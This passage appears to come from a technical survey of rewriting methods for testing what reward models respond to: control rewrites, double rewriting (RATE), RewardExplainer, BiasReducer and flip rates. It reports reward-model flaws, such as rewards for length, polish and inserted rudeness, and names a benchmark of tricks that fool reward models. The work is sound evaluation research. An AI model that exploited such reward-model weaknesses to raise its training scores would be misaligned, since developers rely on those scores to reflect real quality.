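A control rewrite serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial, which lets researchers subtract the effect of taking any pill at all. The rewriter puts each source text through the same critique and revision steps, but with no principle or an irrelevant one. For each text, the tester then subtracts the control's effect from the effect of each real principle.

The result depends on the instruction used for the control. Suppose c is 2 and the four principles have the same t values as before:

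| Control | Its mean effect | What remains for A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the response but keep its content | 1.2 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 |
| A perfect control | 2.0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Improve the response | 2.3 | −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.3 |

A control that only rewords the response accounts for smoother prose and better spelling but doesn't fill in missing content, so it removes too little. A control that asks for an improved response also fills in that content, but the result is often more honest and kinder, so it removes part of what the tester wants to measure. Running both controls would give a rough range for each principle's effect.

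An irrelevant principle keeps the instructions closest to the real ones, but it can have its own effect, such as taking the response off topic. Averaging over several irrelevant principles would make the result depend less on any one of them.

Each control subtracts the same average amount from every principle's effect, so it can't correct the principles' ranking. It does help the tester judge whether a principle has any effect and compare models that reward polish to different degrees. The tester should report the remaining effects in standard deviations, because shares would again be undefined in the last row of the table.

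Marx's post doesn't report a control rewrite, but other kinds of research have used similar comparisons. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on writing tasks, revising without feedback produced about two-thirds of the gain from revising with a general-purpose model's critique. If reward scores behave similarly, c could easily be larger than most of the t values. Wu and colleagues' paraphrases are also rewrites without a principle, but they mainly report changes in accuracy, which a tester can't subtract from changes in score.

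### Matching the length

A tester can also tell the rewriter to keep the length similar, or discard rewrites that are much longer than the original. Bharadwaj and colleagues aimed for roughly equal lengths in their jargon pairs. The rewrite in Marx's fish example could have matched the original's length of eight words: "Please don't, my friend. Fish are friends too!" This version still removes the joke and the typing error, so matching the length doesn't prevent other off-target changes. Some principles, such as one requiring the AI to explain its reasoning, also need extra words.

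Rewriters don't always follow narrow instructions, either. *VoirDire* (2026) uses GPT-4 rewrites meant to add only formatting or references, and notes that the rewrites may also reword or expand the answer.

Another option is to estimate how much each extra word changes the score and subtract that amount. The estimate should come from responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues warn that a length correction based on all prompts may not work within a single prompt. Longer responses may score higher overall just because they answer different questions.

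Fein and colleagues changed the reward model instead of the texts. They averaged its internal activity over padded answers and over short ones, treated the difference as a direction that represents length, and removed that direction before the model calculated a score. In the older reward model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. A tester could score the same rewrites with and without this correction to measure how much of an effect depends on length. The corrected model is only a diagnostic tool, though, because developers would normally train with the original.

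### Using several rewriters

Marx used only one rewriter, so its habits could have influenced the order of the principles. Repeating the test with rewriters from several companies would reveal this. Żatuchin's analysis offers a way to separate the influences. Applied to one principle, with scores from different reward models on a common scale, it would be

effectᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i and j are related] + noise.

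Here μ is the average effect, aᵢ is the contribution of rewriter i, bⱼ is the contribution of reward model j, and γ is the bonus when the two belong to the same family. If aᵢ varies a lot, the measured sensitivity depends heavily on which rewriter is used.

Adding models is more useful than adding texts. Żatuchin estimated the chance that different designs would detect a preference of five percentage points for a model's own text. Five models with 3,000 comparisons for each pairing of writer and judge had an 85% chance. Eight models with 200 comparisons per pairing had an 86% chance, with about a sixth as many comparisons in total.

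If every rewriter finishes broken sentences and tidies the formatting, averaging their results doesn't remove the part of c that those habits cause. People could avoid most of this polish by making small edits to a few dozen texts by hand, but thousands of rewrites would take too long. Reber and colleagues keep the automatic rewriter and use double rewriting, so that both of the texts they compare have its polish.

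## Correcting the distortion by rewriting in both directions

Double rewriting corrects for the rewriter's polish by comparing two rewrites. The rewriter revises a response towards the principle, then revises the result away from it. Both texts have the polish, so the difference between their scores should reflect only the effect of the principle.

Reber and colleagues call their version of this method RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. They tested it on attributes such as length, sentiment and helpfulness. Constitutional principles are harder to test this way, because the rewriter has to make a response less honest or less kind, and developers train aligned models not to do that.

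### What RATE estimates

RATE treats an attribute of a text the way a medical trial treats a drug. Imagine two versions of a response that are identical except that Y(1) has the attribute and Y(0) lacks it. The average treatment effect (ATE) is

ATE = E[r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0))],

where X is the query, r is the reward model's score and E is the average over all texts. A dataset contains only one of the two versions of each response, so a rewriter has to supply the other.

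The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only texts that already have the attribute, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers only texts that lack it. For kindness, the ATT is how much reward kind responses would lose on average if they weren't kind, and the ATU is how much reward unkind responses would gain on average if they were kind. Reber and colleagues found that the two can differ substantially for the same reward model.

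Marx's source texts are rejected responses, many of which probably break the principles, so a double-rewriting version of Marx's test would mainly estimate the ATU. A developer whose chatbot is already honest may care more about the ATT, because it measures how strongly the reward model would penalise the chatbot for starting to lie. Estimating the ATT requires honest source texts.

### The procedure

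1. Label each source text as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Have the rewriter switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have the rewriter switch the attribute back in the text it has just written.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average the results separately for texts that had the attribute (the ATT) and texts that lacked it (the ATU). The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the number of texts in each group.

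The source text's own score never enters the calculation. Single rewriting, which Marx used, compares the first rewrite with the source text instead.

Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews and an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, and it wrote "Great to see some of my favorite stars", which also corrected the spelling without being told to. This version scored −5.6. The second rewrite, which made the review start with a vowel again, began "It was great to see" and also scored −5.6.

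- Single rewriting: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. The reward model appears to penalise opening vowels.
- Double rewriting: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The vowel makes no difference.

The same arithmetic applies to a principle. Suppose a dishonest source text scores −3.0, a revision towards honesty scores 1.0, and a revision back to dishonesty scores −0.2.

- Single rewriting: 1.0 − (−3.0) = 4.0.
- Double rewriting: 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2.

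The other 2.8 points are the difference in score between the source text and the text revised back. Both texts are dishonest, so if the return rewrite worked, the reward model gave these points for polish. The average difference over many texts is an estimate of the shared rewrite effect.

Double rewriting, unlike a control rewrite, can also change how the principles rank, because the gap is specific to each principle. If honesty rewrites are much longer than kindness rewrites, and the return rewrites keep the extra length, the correction for honesty will be larger and the two principles may swap ranks.

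### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer under two assumptions. They divide the properties of a text into the attribute itself, properties the rewriter never changes (such as topic and language), and properties it may change by accident (such as grammar).

The first assumption is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the rewriter must be as likely to correct a typing error when adding the attribute as when removing it, though it doesn't have to make the same change every time.

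The second assumption is that accidental changes add to the score without interacting with the attribute. The score then splits into f, which depends on the attribute and the properties that stay fixed, and g, which depends on the accidental changes. For a source text that lacks the attribute,

score of first rewrite = f(with) + g(first changes)

score of second rewrite = f(without) + g(second changes).

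Subtracting gives f(with) − f(without), plus the difference between the two g terms. Under the first assumption, the g terms have the same average, so their average difference approaches zero over many texts. Under the second assumption, f(with) − f(without) is also the effect the attribute would have had in the source text's original wording.

The theorem states that the three estimates are then unbiased and that their typical error halves when the number of texts quadruples. It also requires that the scores are bounded and that the texts are an independent sample from a population that includes both kinds. Because the errors cancel only on average, the 1.2 from a single text is weak evidence. Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can work at all, which isn't obvious in advance. The theorem doesn't establish whether its assumptions hold for a particular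 rewriter and principle.

The second assumption could easily fail for a principle. Suppose that honesty adds 1.0 to the score of a rough, misspelled response, and that polish adds 1.0 to the score of an honest response but only 0.2 to that of a dishonest one. Among polished responses, honesty is then worth 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, so double rewriting will return 1.8 instead of 1.0. Although 1.8 doesn't describe the source texts, it may be the more useful figure, since a reward model in training mostly scores the polished output of a modern language model.

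### How well RATE works

Reber and colleagues checked RATE on cases where they already knew the answer, including the film reviews. In reviews that start with a vowel, they raised the share of misspelled words and tracked three estimates of the vowel's effect. The estimates from single rewriting and from a plain comparison of the original reviews became increasingly negative, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

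Let t be the true effect of an attribute. Under single rewriting, a text that lacks the attribute gives an estimate of t + c₀, where c₀ is the effect of polish on such texts. A text that has the attribute gives t − c₁, where c₁ is the effect of polish on those texts, because the polished rewrite is the version without the attribute. With equal numbers of both, the average is t + (c₀ − c₁)/2, so polish cancels if it helps both kinds of text equally. Here, the typing errors made c₁ larger than c₀, which pushed the estimate below zero. In Marx's test, nearly every text needs revising towards the principle, so little offsets c₀.

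The second check replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, a small model that rates how positive a text is. Length should hardly affect its ratings. The researchers changed the mix of reviews until all the positive ones were long and all the negative ones were short. The plain comparison then showed a large effect of length. Both rewriting methods gave estimates close to zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the mix changed, while the double-rewrite estimate didn't.

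A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM, an open reward model, using responses that people had rated. Nobody knows the true effect, but it should stay the same when the mix of texts changes. As helpful responses became more likely to be complex, the effect estimated by plain comparison grew. The estimates from single and double rewriting changed much less, and the double rewriting estimate changed the least.

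They then applied both methods to several of the top reward models on RewardBench. The plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Much of the apparent preference for long responses therefore came from other features that long responses tend to have. The games company NCSOFT had built a reward model to correct several biases in an older one, FsfairX, including the preference for length. By RATE's estimates, the new model improved on FsfairX less than it first seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

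These results don't make length bias an illusion, since Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models still favoured longer responses after double rewriting.

Rewriting each text twice is cheap. Using GPT-4o to rewrite about 25,000 film reviews twice cost roughly $60. At that rate, the 8,000 rewrites needed for 200 texts and twenty principles would cost about $10, plus the cost of critiques.

### Writing against a principle

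The first assumption is the most likely to fail in a constitutional test. If the principle is honesty, one of the two rewrites has to introduce a falsehood. If the principle is avoiding harm and the query asks how to shoplift, one rewrite has to supply shoplifting tips. An aligned model may refuse. The return text will then be about as harmless as the first rewrite, so the double-rewrite effect will be close to zero however much the reward model penalises harm.

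There is good evidence that aligned models write less convincingly when the text goes against their values. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading language models play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other language models then marked each performance down for anything out of character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Among the villains' traits, hypocrisy and deceit led to the largest deductions, followed closely by selfishness.

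The models often replaced cunning with crude aggression. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a paranoid king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match in which she insults him and he threatens violence. A rewriter with the same tendency might make a response rude when asked to make it subtly deceptive. The measured effect of honesty would then include the effect of rudeness on the reward model's score.

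This was role-play, and a rewriter that only has to change a sentence or two may do better. The models were also all ordinary chatbots, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safety training, which Yi and colleagues blame, from the possibility that villains are harder to write. But Bell and colleagues' rewriter similarly held back when its constitution called for harm.

Milder faults seem much easier to produce. Bharadwaj and colleagues got vague, flattering and jargon-filled answers from GPT-4o. Srivastava and colleagues also had language models degrade one quality of an answer at a time, but they describe the rewrites as approximations because producing an ideal counterfactual text is intractable. A tester can therefore probably get a less relevant or less clear response easily. It is more doubtful that a tester can get responses that deceive or help with crimes, which matters for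 Marx's test because its queries are mostly provocative.

A return rewrite can fail even when the rewriter doesn't refuse the instruction. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, a user asks for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original answer lists five with their chart positions. Told to make it unhelpful, GPT-4o wrote "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Told to make that helpful again, it invited the user to explore some songs but didn't name any. The three answers scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, in that order. Single rewriting gives an effect of 0.043, and double rewriting gives 0.009. The second figure is smaller only because the second rewrite didn't restore the helpfulness, so the single-rewrite figure is probably closer to the truth here.

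Other samples show the same problem. The paper also lists eight randomly chosen samples from the helpfulness experiment, seven of which started out helpful. The double-rewrite effect is smaller than the single-rewrite effect in six of the seven, and in three it is negative, meaning the version rewritten to be helpful scored lower than the unhelpful one. Once the first rewrite removes information, the second rewrite can't restore it.

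The return rewrite can also go too far. In a sample from the sentiment experiment, the original answer mildly recommends bouillabaisse, a seafood soup. GPT-4o first rewrote the answer to call the soup a "wonderful example", then rewrote it again to call the soup a "disappointing example". The three versions scored 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051. The single-rewrite effect is 0.002 and the double-rewrite effect is 0.052. The second is much larger because it compares praise with a complaint rather than with the original mild recommendation. In a constitutional test, a mildly evasive response could likewise become a blatant lie after two rewrites.

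A timid return rewrite therefore makes the principle look less important than it is, and an exaggerated one makes it look more important. Accidental changes that occur in only one direction add another error. For example, if the rewriter adds a warning to every dishonest version, and the reward model gives 0.5 points for warnings, the 1.2 in the worked example should have been 1.7.

### Adding and removing behaviours

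In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the two directions to different responses to check explanations of a reward model's scores. They train a language model to compare two responses to the same query and name behaviours that could explain why one scored higher, such as inviting the user to clarify the question. A rewriter then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

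Requiring both results gives some protection against polish. If t is the effect of the behaviour and c is the effect of polish, adding the behaviour changes the score by t + c and removing it changes the score by −t + c. Polish alone could make the first check succeed, but it makes the second harder to pass. A tester can also separate the two effects, since t is half the difference between the changes and c is half their sum.

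In one published example, the query is "Why are waves always on land?" and the behaviour is asking which type of wave the user means. Adding this question to the low-scoring response raised its score from −4.156 to −1.688, a gain of 2.468. Removing a similar invitation from the high-scoring response lowered its score from 4.625 to 4.312, a loss of 0.313. This gives about 1.39 for t and 1.08 for c. However, the added question replaced an irrelevant one about whether the moon has water waves, and deleting that one probably accounts for at least part of c. The calculation is also valid only if the behaviour is worth the same in both responses, but a clarifying question may improve a confused answer more than a good one.

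He and colleagues trained their explainer in two stages. It first learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, then to favour explanations that had passed both checks over those that had not. They tested it on 300 new pairs of responses, with three explanations for each. The table shows the results for the FsfairX reward model, with an explainer built on Qwen3-4B. An earlier method, contrastive explanations, chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

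| Source of explanations | Score rose after adding | Score fell after removing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| RewardExplainer, first stage only | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| RewardExplainer, both stages | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped. But across three reward models and three explainers, only 38% to 48% of the fully trained explainers' plausible-sounding explanations passed both checks. In eight of the nine combinations, adding a behaviour succeeded more often than removing one. Polish common to both kinds of rewrite would produce this pattern, and so would rewriters that are worse at removing behaviours.

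The researchers have direct evidence that rewriters are worse at it. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite 50 pairs of responses using three methods, then had two language models rate the edits from 1 to 10. A high rating meant the edit changed the behaviour and nothing else.

| Method | Judge | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edit | GPT-5-mini | 3.17 | 1.82 |
| Random edit | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.33 | 4.21 |
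| Direct instruction to add or remove | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Direct instruction to add or remove | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Evidence-guided editing | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Evidence-guided editing | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

With a direct instruction, the removals were rated 1.0 to 1.4 points worse than the additions. The published examples are harmless behaviours, such as answering the question before giving background, so a tendency to avoid bad behaviour can't explain the gap. Rewriting errors can therefore depend on direction even in easy cases, contrary to RATE's first assumption. The ratings don't measure how much these errors would distort a reward model's scores.

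Evidence-guided editing cut the gap to about 0.3 points. A language model first picks out short phrases that show the behaviour, and the rewriter then uses them to guide its edits. This method skips behaviours that aren't clearly stronger in the higher-scoring response, so some of its advantage may come from easier cases. GPT-5-mini graded its own edits, but GPT-4.1-mini ranked the two targeted methods in the same order.

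He and colleagues also used the explanations to retrain reward models. They looked for behaviours that had passed both checks on pairs where the reward model's ranking differed from people's. For RM-Mistral-7B, they found six suspicious behaviours, including padding, needlessly formal language and repeating the user's details. They had GPT-4o add such behaviours to rejected responses, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the chosen response higher.

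On RewardHackBench, a benchmark of tricks that fool reward models, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.8% for FsfairX, from 70.2% to 78.7% for RM-Mistral-7B, and from 76.9% to 78.0% for a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Much of this came from the extra training alone, since the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy to 74.8%, 76.2% and 77.6%. The targeted rewrites therefore account for 0.4 to 3.1 points. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, accuracy changed by less than two points.

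### Improving the return rewrite

Evidence-guided editing should suit double rewriting. After the first rewrite, the tester can compare the two texts and find the words that determine whether the text follows the principle. If the rewriter changed "Sydney" to "Canberra" and also corrected the spelling, the tester can instruct it to change only "Canberra" back to "Sydney". The spelling stays corrected, as RATE requires. The instruction also doesn't mention lying, so an aligned model is probably less likely to resist it.

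The tester can prevent lost content by giving the rewriter a list of the claims that the first rewrite removed from the source text. Supplying the whole source text would be riskier because the rewriter might copy it, including its typing errors, and the comparison would then be the same as with single rewriting.

An instruction to remove a quality, such as "remove the expressions of sympathy", is less likely to overshoot or trigger a refusal than an instruction to produce its opposite, such as "make this response cruel". Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote a separate return instruction for each feature, and a tester can do the same for each principle.

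Telling the model that the task is only an exercise may not be enough. Yi and colleagues told their models that they were expert actors playing a part, and the models still performed worse as villains. Letting them reason before answering didn't help either. The choice of model made more difference. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored 2.96 as a villain, while Qwen3-Max scored 2.33. Rank on a general chatbot leaderboard was a poor predictor of villain scores, so a tester should try several rewriters on a sample of texts. Testers with access to a model that has no harmlessness training, like the original Constitutional AI rewriter, could also try that. The same model should write both the honest and the dishonest version, because the differing habits of two models won't cancel out.

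Some return rewrites won't fully undo the first rewrite, and a judge model's ratings can partly correct for this. In the worked example, suppose the judge rates the source text 2 for honesty, the first rewrite 4 and the return rewrite 3. The return rewrite removed only half of the added honesty, so the 1.2-point change in score corresponds to one rating point instead of two. If the score rises evenly with the rating, the full change in honesty adds about 2.4 points to the score, and polish accounts for the other 1.6 of the 4.0. If the return rewrite gets the same rating as the first, the tester should discard it and count it as a failure. The double-rewrite effect isn't reliable for a principle with many failures.

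A tester can check in two ways whether the errors cancel. The first is to use Reber and colleagues' typing-error experiment as a routine test, adding errors to a random half of the source texts and checking that the double-rewrite effect is the same for both halves. The second is to rewrite the text towards the principle once more. If this third version consistently scores higher than the first, each rewrite is still adding polish. The return version therefore had more polish than the first, and the original comparison understated the principle's effect. Neither check would catch a warning that the rewriter adds to every dishonest version and deletes from every honest one, so the tester also has to read some of the rewrites.

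### Finding what all rewrites have in common

Researchers with access to a reward model's internal activity can also look for the shared change there. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, work with reward models that compute a score as

r = w · h + b,

where h is a long list of numbers representing the response, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A rewrite changes h by some amount δ, and so changes the score by w · δ.

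Suppose making a response more confident changes h by a, making it less confident changes h by −a, and any rewrite by the same model adds m. The two rewrites then change h by a + m and −a + m. Averaging these changes cancels the effect of confidence and leaves m, the effect of rewriting itself.

BiasReducer learns this separation instead of calculating it from a simple average. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference between two responses with a limited number of active features. The researchers assign one feature to each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (agreeing with or deferring to the user). They assign an eighth, the "artifact" feature, to the rewriting itself.

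Training on the rewrites separates these features. The confidence feature has to rise when a rewrite adds confidence and fall when one removes it. The artifact feature has to move the same way for both kinds of rewrite, and more strongly than any other feature. A change that accompanies every rewrite, such as tidier wording, should therefore affect the artifact feature rather than the confidence feature. For verbosity and emojis, Liu and colleagues also subtract a matched control rewrite.

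To repair reward models, they adjust the weights w so that the score depends less on attributes such as length, and they leave the artifact feature out of these adjustments. The best version raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, averaged across five reward models. They also used RM-Mistral-7B, before and after the repair, to train Qwen3-4B. With the repaired version, the average response was 285 words long instead of 331, and an independent judge rated its quality 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. Training without the artifact feature made the repairs less effective on all three benchmarks but had little effect on how well the other features matched their attributes.

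A tester may not need the internal activity to measure sensitivity. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so averaging the score changes over equal numbers of rewrites in each direction gives exactly w · m, the effect of polish on the score. The internal activity is more useful for finding out what the shared change consists of, for example by checking whether m resembles the change that extra length or formatting produces.

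Like RATE, BiasReducer can miss distortions that the rewriter introduces in only one direction. If warnings appear only in the dishonest versions, the network may treat them as part of dishonesty because they aren't common to all rewrites. BiasReducer's seven attributes mostly avoid this problem, because an aligned model is unlikely to resist adding emojis or cutting words. Sycophancy is the closest of them to a constitutional principle, and nobody has yet tried the method on honesty or harm.

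## What rewriting tests have found in particular reward models

Marx tested two small reward models and found that they responded to constitutional principles in nearly the same way. Two other teams rewrote text for related purposes, and both tested the same older reward model, so their results can be checked against each other. One method that scores text without rewriting it showed large differences between the two models Marx tested.

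### Two models from one developer

In *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, Marx tested two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The paper reports that revision generally raised the scores. Both models were most sensitive, by mean effect, to "The AI should have good qualities" and "The AI should tell the truth". The two models differed little on any given principle.

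Marx also compared the two groups of voters, using only the principles unique to each group's list. The shares added up to slightly more for group 0. Marx suggests that the reward model might favour that group's principles.

The high rank of "good qualities" isn't surprising, because the principle is so broad. The honesty result is more interesting but harder to interpret, because making a rejected response truthful often means fixing other problems in it too.

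The more the effects vary across texts, the less finely 200 texts can rank the principles. Suppose the difference between two principles' effects has a standard deviation of 2 points across texts. The standard error of the mean difference would be 2/√200, or 0.14 points, giving a 95% confidence interval of ±0.28 points. A Bonferroni correction for all 190 pairs of principles would widen this to about ±0.52. The test could then separate two principles whose mean effects differed by a full point, but it couldn't rank twenty principles if adjacent ones differed by 0.1 points. Marx published the scores of the source texts and the rewrites, so anyone can calculate the actual intervals.

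Testing more texts wouldn't make two models a better sample of reward models. If the two differ, the cause could be the base model, the number of parameters or chance in training. If they look alike, they may share values, or the test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them. Marx attributes the similarity to the shared training data, but a large rewrite effect common to both models would also produce it.

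The comparison between the voter groups is even weaker, because the small gap could come from sampling error or from one group's principles leading to longer rewrites. Neither group gains from having more principles, since both lists are the same length once the shared principles are removed.

### Fifteen attributes and the preference flip rate

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 attributes instead of constitutional principles. The attributes include harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, clarity, verbosity and avoiding an answer. The paper started from pairs of responses to the same query, and called the response that the reward model scored higher "chosen" and the other "rejected".

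GPT-4o rewrote each response in two steps:

1. It listed the words in the response that were relevant to each attribute.
2. It rewrote the response once for each attribute, keeping the changes centred on those words. It made the chosen response worse and the rejected response better.

The researchers then checked whether each rewrite reversed the reward model's choice. If y₊ is the chosen response, y₋ is the rejected one and a prime marks a rewrite, the choice flips when

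r(x, y₊′) < r(x, y₋) for a worsened chosen response, or

r(x, y₋′) > r(x, y₊) for an improved rejected response.

An attribute's preference flip rate is the proportion of comparisons in which rewriting an answer for that attribute flips the reward model's choice. In one example, a user asks for advice about a school exam. Rewriting the chosen answer to be vague lowered its score, but not below that of the rejected answer. Rewriting it to encourage cheating flipped the choice.

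Flip rates have no units, so they can be compared between reward models that score on different scales. However, they depend on the gap between the two responses' original scores. The same loss of quality will flip a reward model's choice more often if that gap is small. On one of the three datasets, one reward model was much more sensitive than the others to all 15 attributes when GPT-4o improved the rejected responses. Because the difference appeared across every attribute, it may reflect smaller score gaps more than different values.

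Jiang and colleagues ran the test with and without the instruction to stay close to the listed words, using a dataset of helpful conversations. With the instruction, 74% of comparisons had at least one rewrite of each response that left the choice unchanged, compared with 13% without it. In the other 87% of comparisons without the instruction, all 15 rewrites of at least one response flipped the choice, whichever attribute GPT-4o was supposed to change. A flip rate can't rank attributes when all of them flip the choice. Marx's templates have no such instruction, which is another reason to expect a large shared rewrite effect in Marx's results.

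Even the restricted rewrites could change more than one attribute, because the prompt for the second step also asked GPT-4o to make the response better or worse overall than the other one. He and colleagues used this contrastive-explanations method as a baseline, and only 19% to 23% of its explanations passed both of their checks, depending on the reward model.

### A check against a partly known answer

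Jiang and colleagues compared three reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source community. Two, v1 and v2, have about 400 million parameters each and the same architecture but different training data. The third, based on the language model Pythia, has 1.4 billion. Only v2's training data included the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf, the collection that Marx's source texts came from. If the method works, it should show that v2 differs from the other two on harmlessness.

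The researchers sampled 500 comparisons from the harmlessness data and kept those on which all three models made the same choice. They gave the models the same rewrites and ranked the 15 attributes by flip rate for each model. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of attribute pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.10 means the rankings agree on about 55% of pairs, and a τ of 0.68 means they agree on about 84%.

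| Models compared | Chosen response made worse | Rejected response made better |
|---|---|---|
| v1 and v2 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| v1 and Pythia | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| v2 and Pythia | 0.10 | 0.73 |

When GPT-4o made the chosen responses worse, v2's ranking differed from the other two. Its choice flipped most often for harmlessness, avoiding an answer, neutrality and "sensitivity" (whether the response involves personal or private information). These are the attributes we would expect harmlessness training to affect, and Jiang and colleagues call the result an encouraging validation.

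The result has two weaknesses. The researchers drew their comparisons from the training portion of the data, so v2 may have seen the original responses. v2 also didn't stand out when GPT-4o improved the rejected responses, possibly because the rewriting added GPT-4o's polish, which all three models may reward.

The direction of the rewrite mattered within each model too. On the harmlessness data, the correlation between a model's attribute rankings for the two directions was 0.18 for v1, 0.49 for v2 and 0.28 for Pythia. On the other two datasets, it was between 0.03 and 0.31. So the attributes that matter most when a good response loses them often differ from those that matter most when a bad response gains them. Marx's test only improves bad responses, and Jiang's test failed to single out v2 in that direction.

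Flip rates can also show that two reward models prefer the same response for different reasons. In one comparison, a user asks about a phone number. One response avoids giving private information, and the other tries to identify the number's owner. Both v1 and v2 scored the first response higher. But v1's choice flipped when GPT-4o made that response less appropriate in tone or less assertive, while v2's flipped only when the rewrite changed its sensitivity or informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2's preference has a more trustworthy basis.

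### When rudeness raises the score

Some rewrites that should have lowered the score raised it. In one comparison, a user wants to bet on dog fights, and the chosen response avoids answering directly. When GPT-4o added "the hell" to make this response less appropriate, the scores from v2 and NCSOFT's much larger bias-corrected reward model both went up.

Jiang and colleagues then checked whether this was an isolated case. Many responses in the harmlessness data dodge a question with something like "What do you mean?", and GPT-4o had often inserted "the hell" to make them less appropriate. The researchers collected 110 of these rewrites and counted how often each reward model scored the rude version higher.

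| Reward model | Rude version scored higher |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 75% |
| v2 | 56% |
| v1 | 51% |
| NCSOFT's model (8 billion parameters) | 30% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 15% |

With 110 comparisons, the margin of error is at most about nine percentage points. The results for v1 and v2 are therefore consistent with the phrase making no difference, while Pythia clearly rewarded it. The Skywork model ranked highest on RewardBench at the time among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but it still scored the rude version higher about one time in seven.

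This is some of the clearest evidence from any rewriting test, because the rewrite adds little more than two words and not much else could have changed the score. Training on harmlessness data also didn't produce the expected result here, since v2 did no better than v1.

The two larger models had other faults in the dog-fight example. Both scored the rejected response higher when it gave more detail on how to spot a winning dog. The Skywork model also raised its score when GPT-4o rewrote the evasive response to offer help. These are single examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

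### Rewrites that were meant to preserve meaning

Revel and colleagues' *SEAL*, which regressed reward scores on labelled features, also uses rewriting to test invariance. They had Mistral 7B rewrite a random 1% of hh-rlhf, about 1,600 of its 160,800 pairs. They told it to change only vocabulary and grammar, keep the meaning and intensity of every sentence, and leave toxic content in place. They then scored the rewrites with the same v2 model that Jiang and colleagues tested.

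The paper's introduction describes texts "rewritten in a more positive tone", but the prompt contained no instruction to make the tone more positive. The researchers found this off-target change by labelling the texts again after rewriting. Some texts became more positive and others less positive.

To guard against changes in meaning, they checked the embedding similarity between each original and its rewrite, which averaged about 0.95. They also filtered the texts by label, focusing their analysis on those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had stayed the same.

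Before rewriting, v2 gave the response people had chosen the higher score in 74% of pairs, compared with 71% after rewriting. The 74% covers the whole dataset, while the 71% covers only the rewritten sample of 1,600 pairs. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about two percentage points, so the fall is probably real but its size is uncertain. Scoring the same 1,600 pairs before and after rewriting would give a better estimate.

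Of the five features the researchers tracked, only tone had a statistically significant link to new disagreements with people. The odds that v2 would switch to the wrong response were 1.13 times as high when the chosen response became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected response became more positive. (The paper's text says "chosen" in both cases, but the symbol in the second case refers to rejected responses.) These effects are small. If the chance of a switch were 10%, odds 1.13 times as high would raise it to about 11%.

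The study's best-known figure, 26%, comes from the original texts and not from the rewrites. It is the share of all 160,800 pairs in which v2 scored the response that people had rejected higher. The abstract instead seems to apply it to the part of the dataset where a language model disagreed with the human choices. The breakdown in Revel and colleagues' results confirms the larger denominator. It compares v2 with an earlier reward model that OpenAssistant hadn't trained on hh-rlhf:

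| Compared with the human choice | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| Both models agreed | 48% |
| Only v2 agreed | 26% |
| Neither model agreed | 18% |
| Only the earlier model agreed | 8% |

The last two rows add up to the 26% in question. The 26% in the second row is a coincidence.

Not all of these disagreements are v2's mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled the texts, rated the two responses equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. When it favoured one, its preference matched the human choice 86% of the time if both reward models had agreed with people, but only 34% of the time if neither had. Many of the human choices in the 26% may therefore be wrong or close to arbitrary, which is consistent with an independent audit that found this dataset to be of poor quality.

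Comparing v2 with the earlier model provides a second check against a partly known answer, because training on hh-rlhf should have raised the scores of harmless texts relative to harmful ones. With other features held equal, harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones in the earlier model and 2.09 points higher in v2. The regression detected this change without any rewriting.

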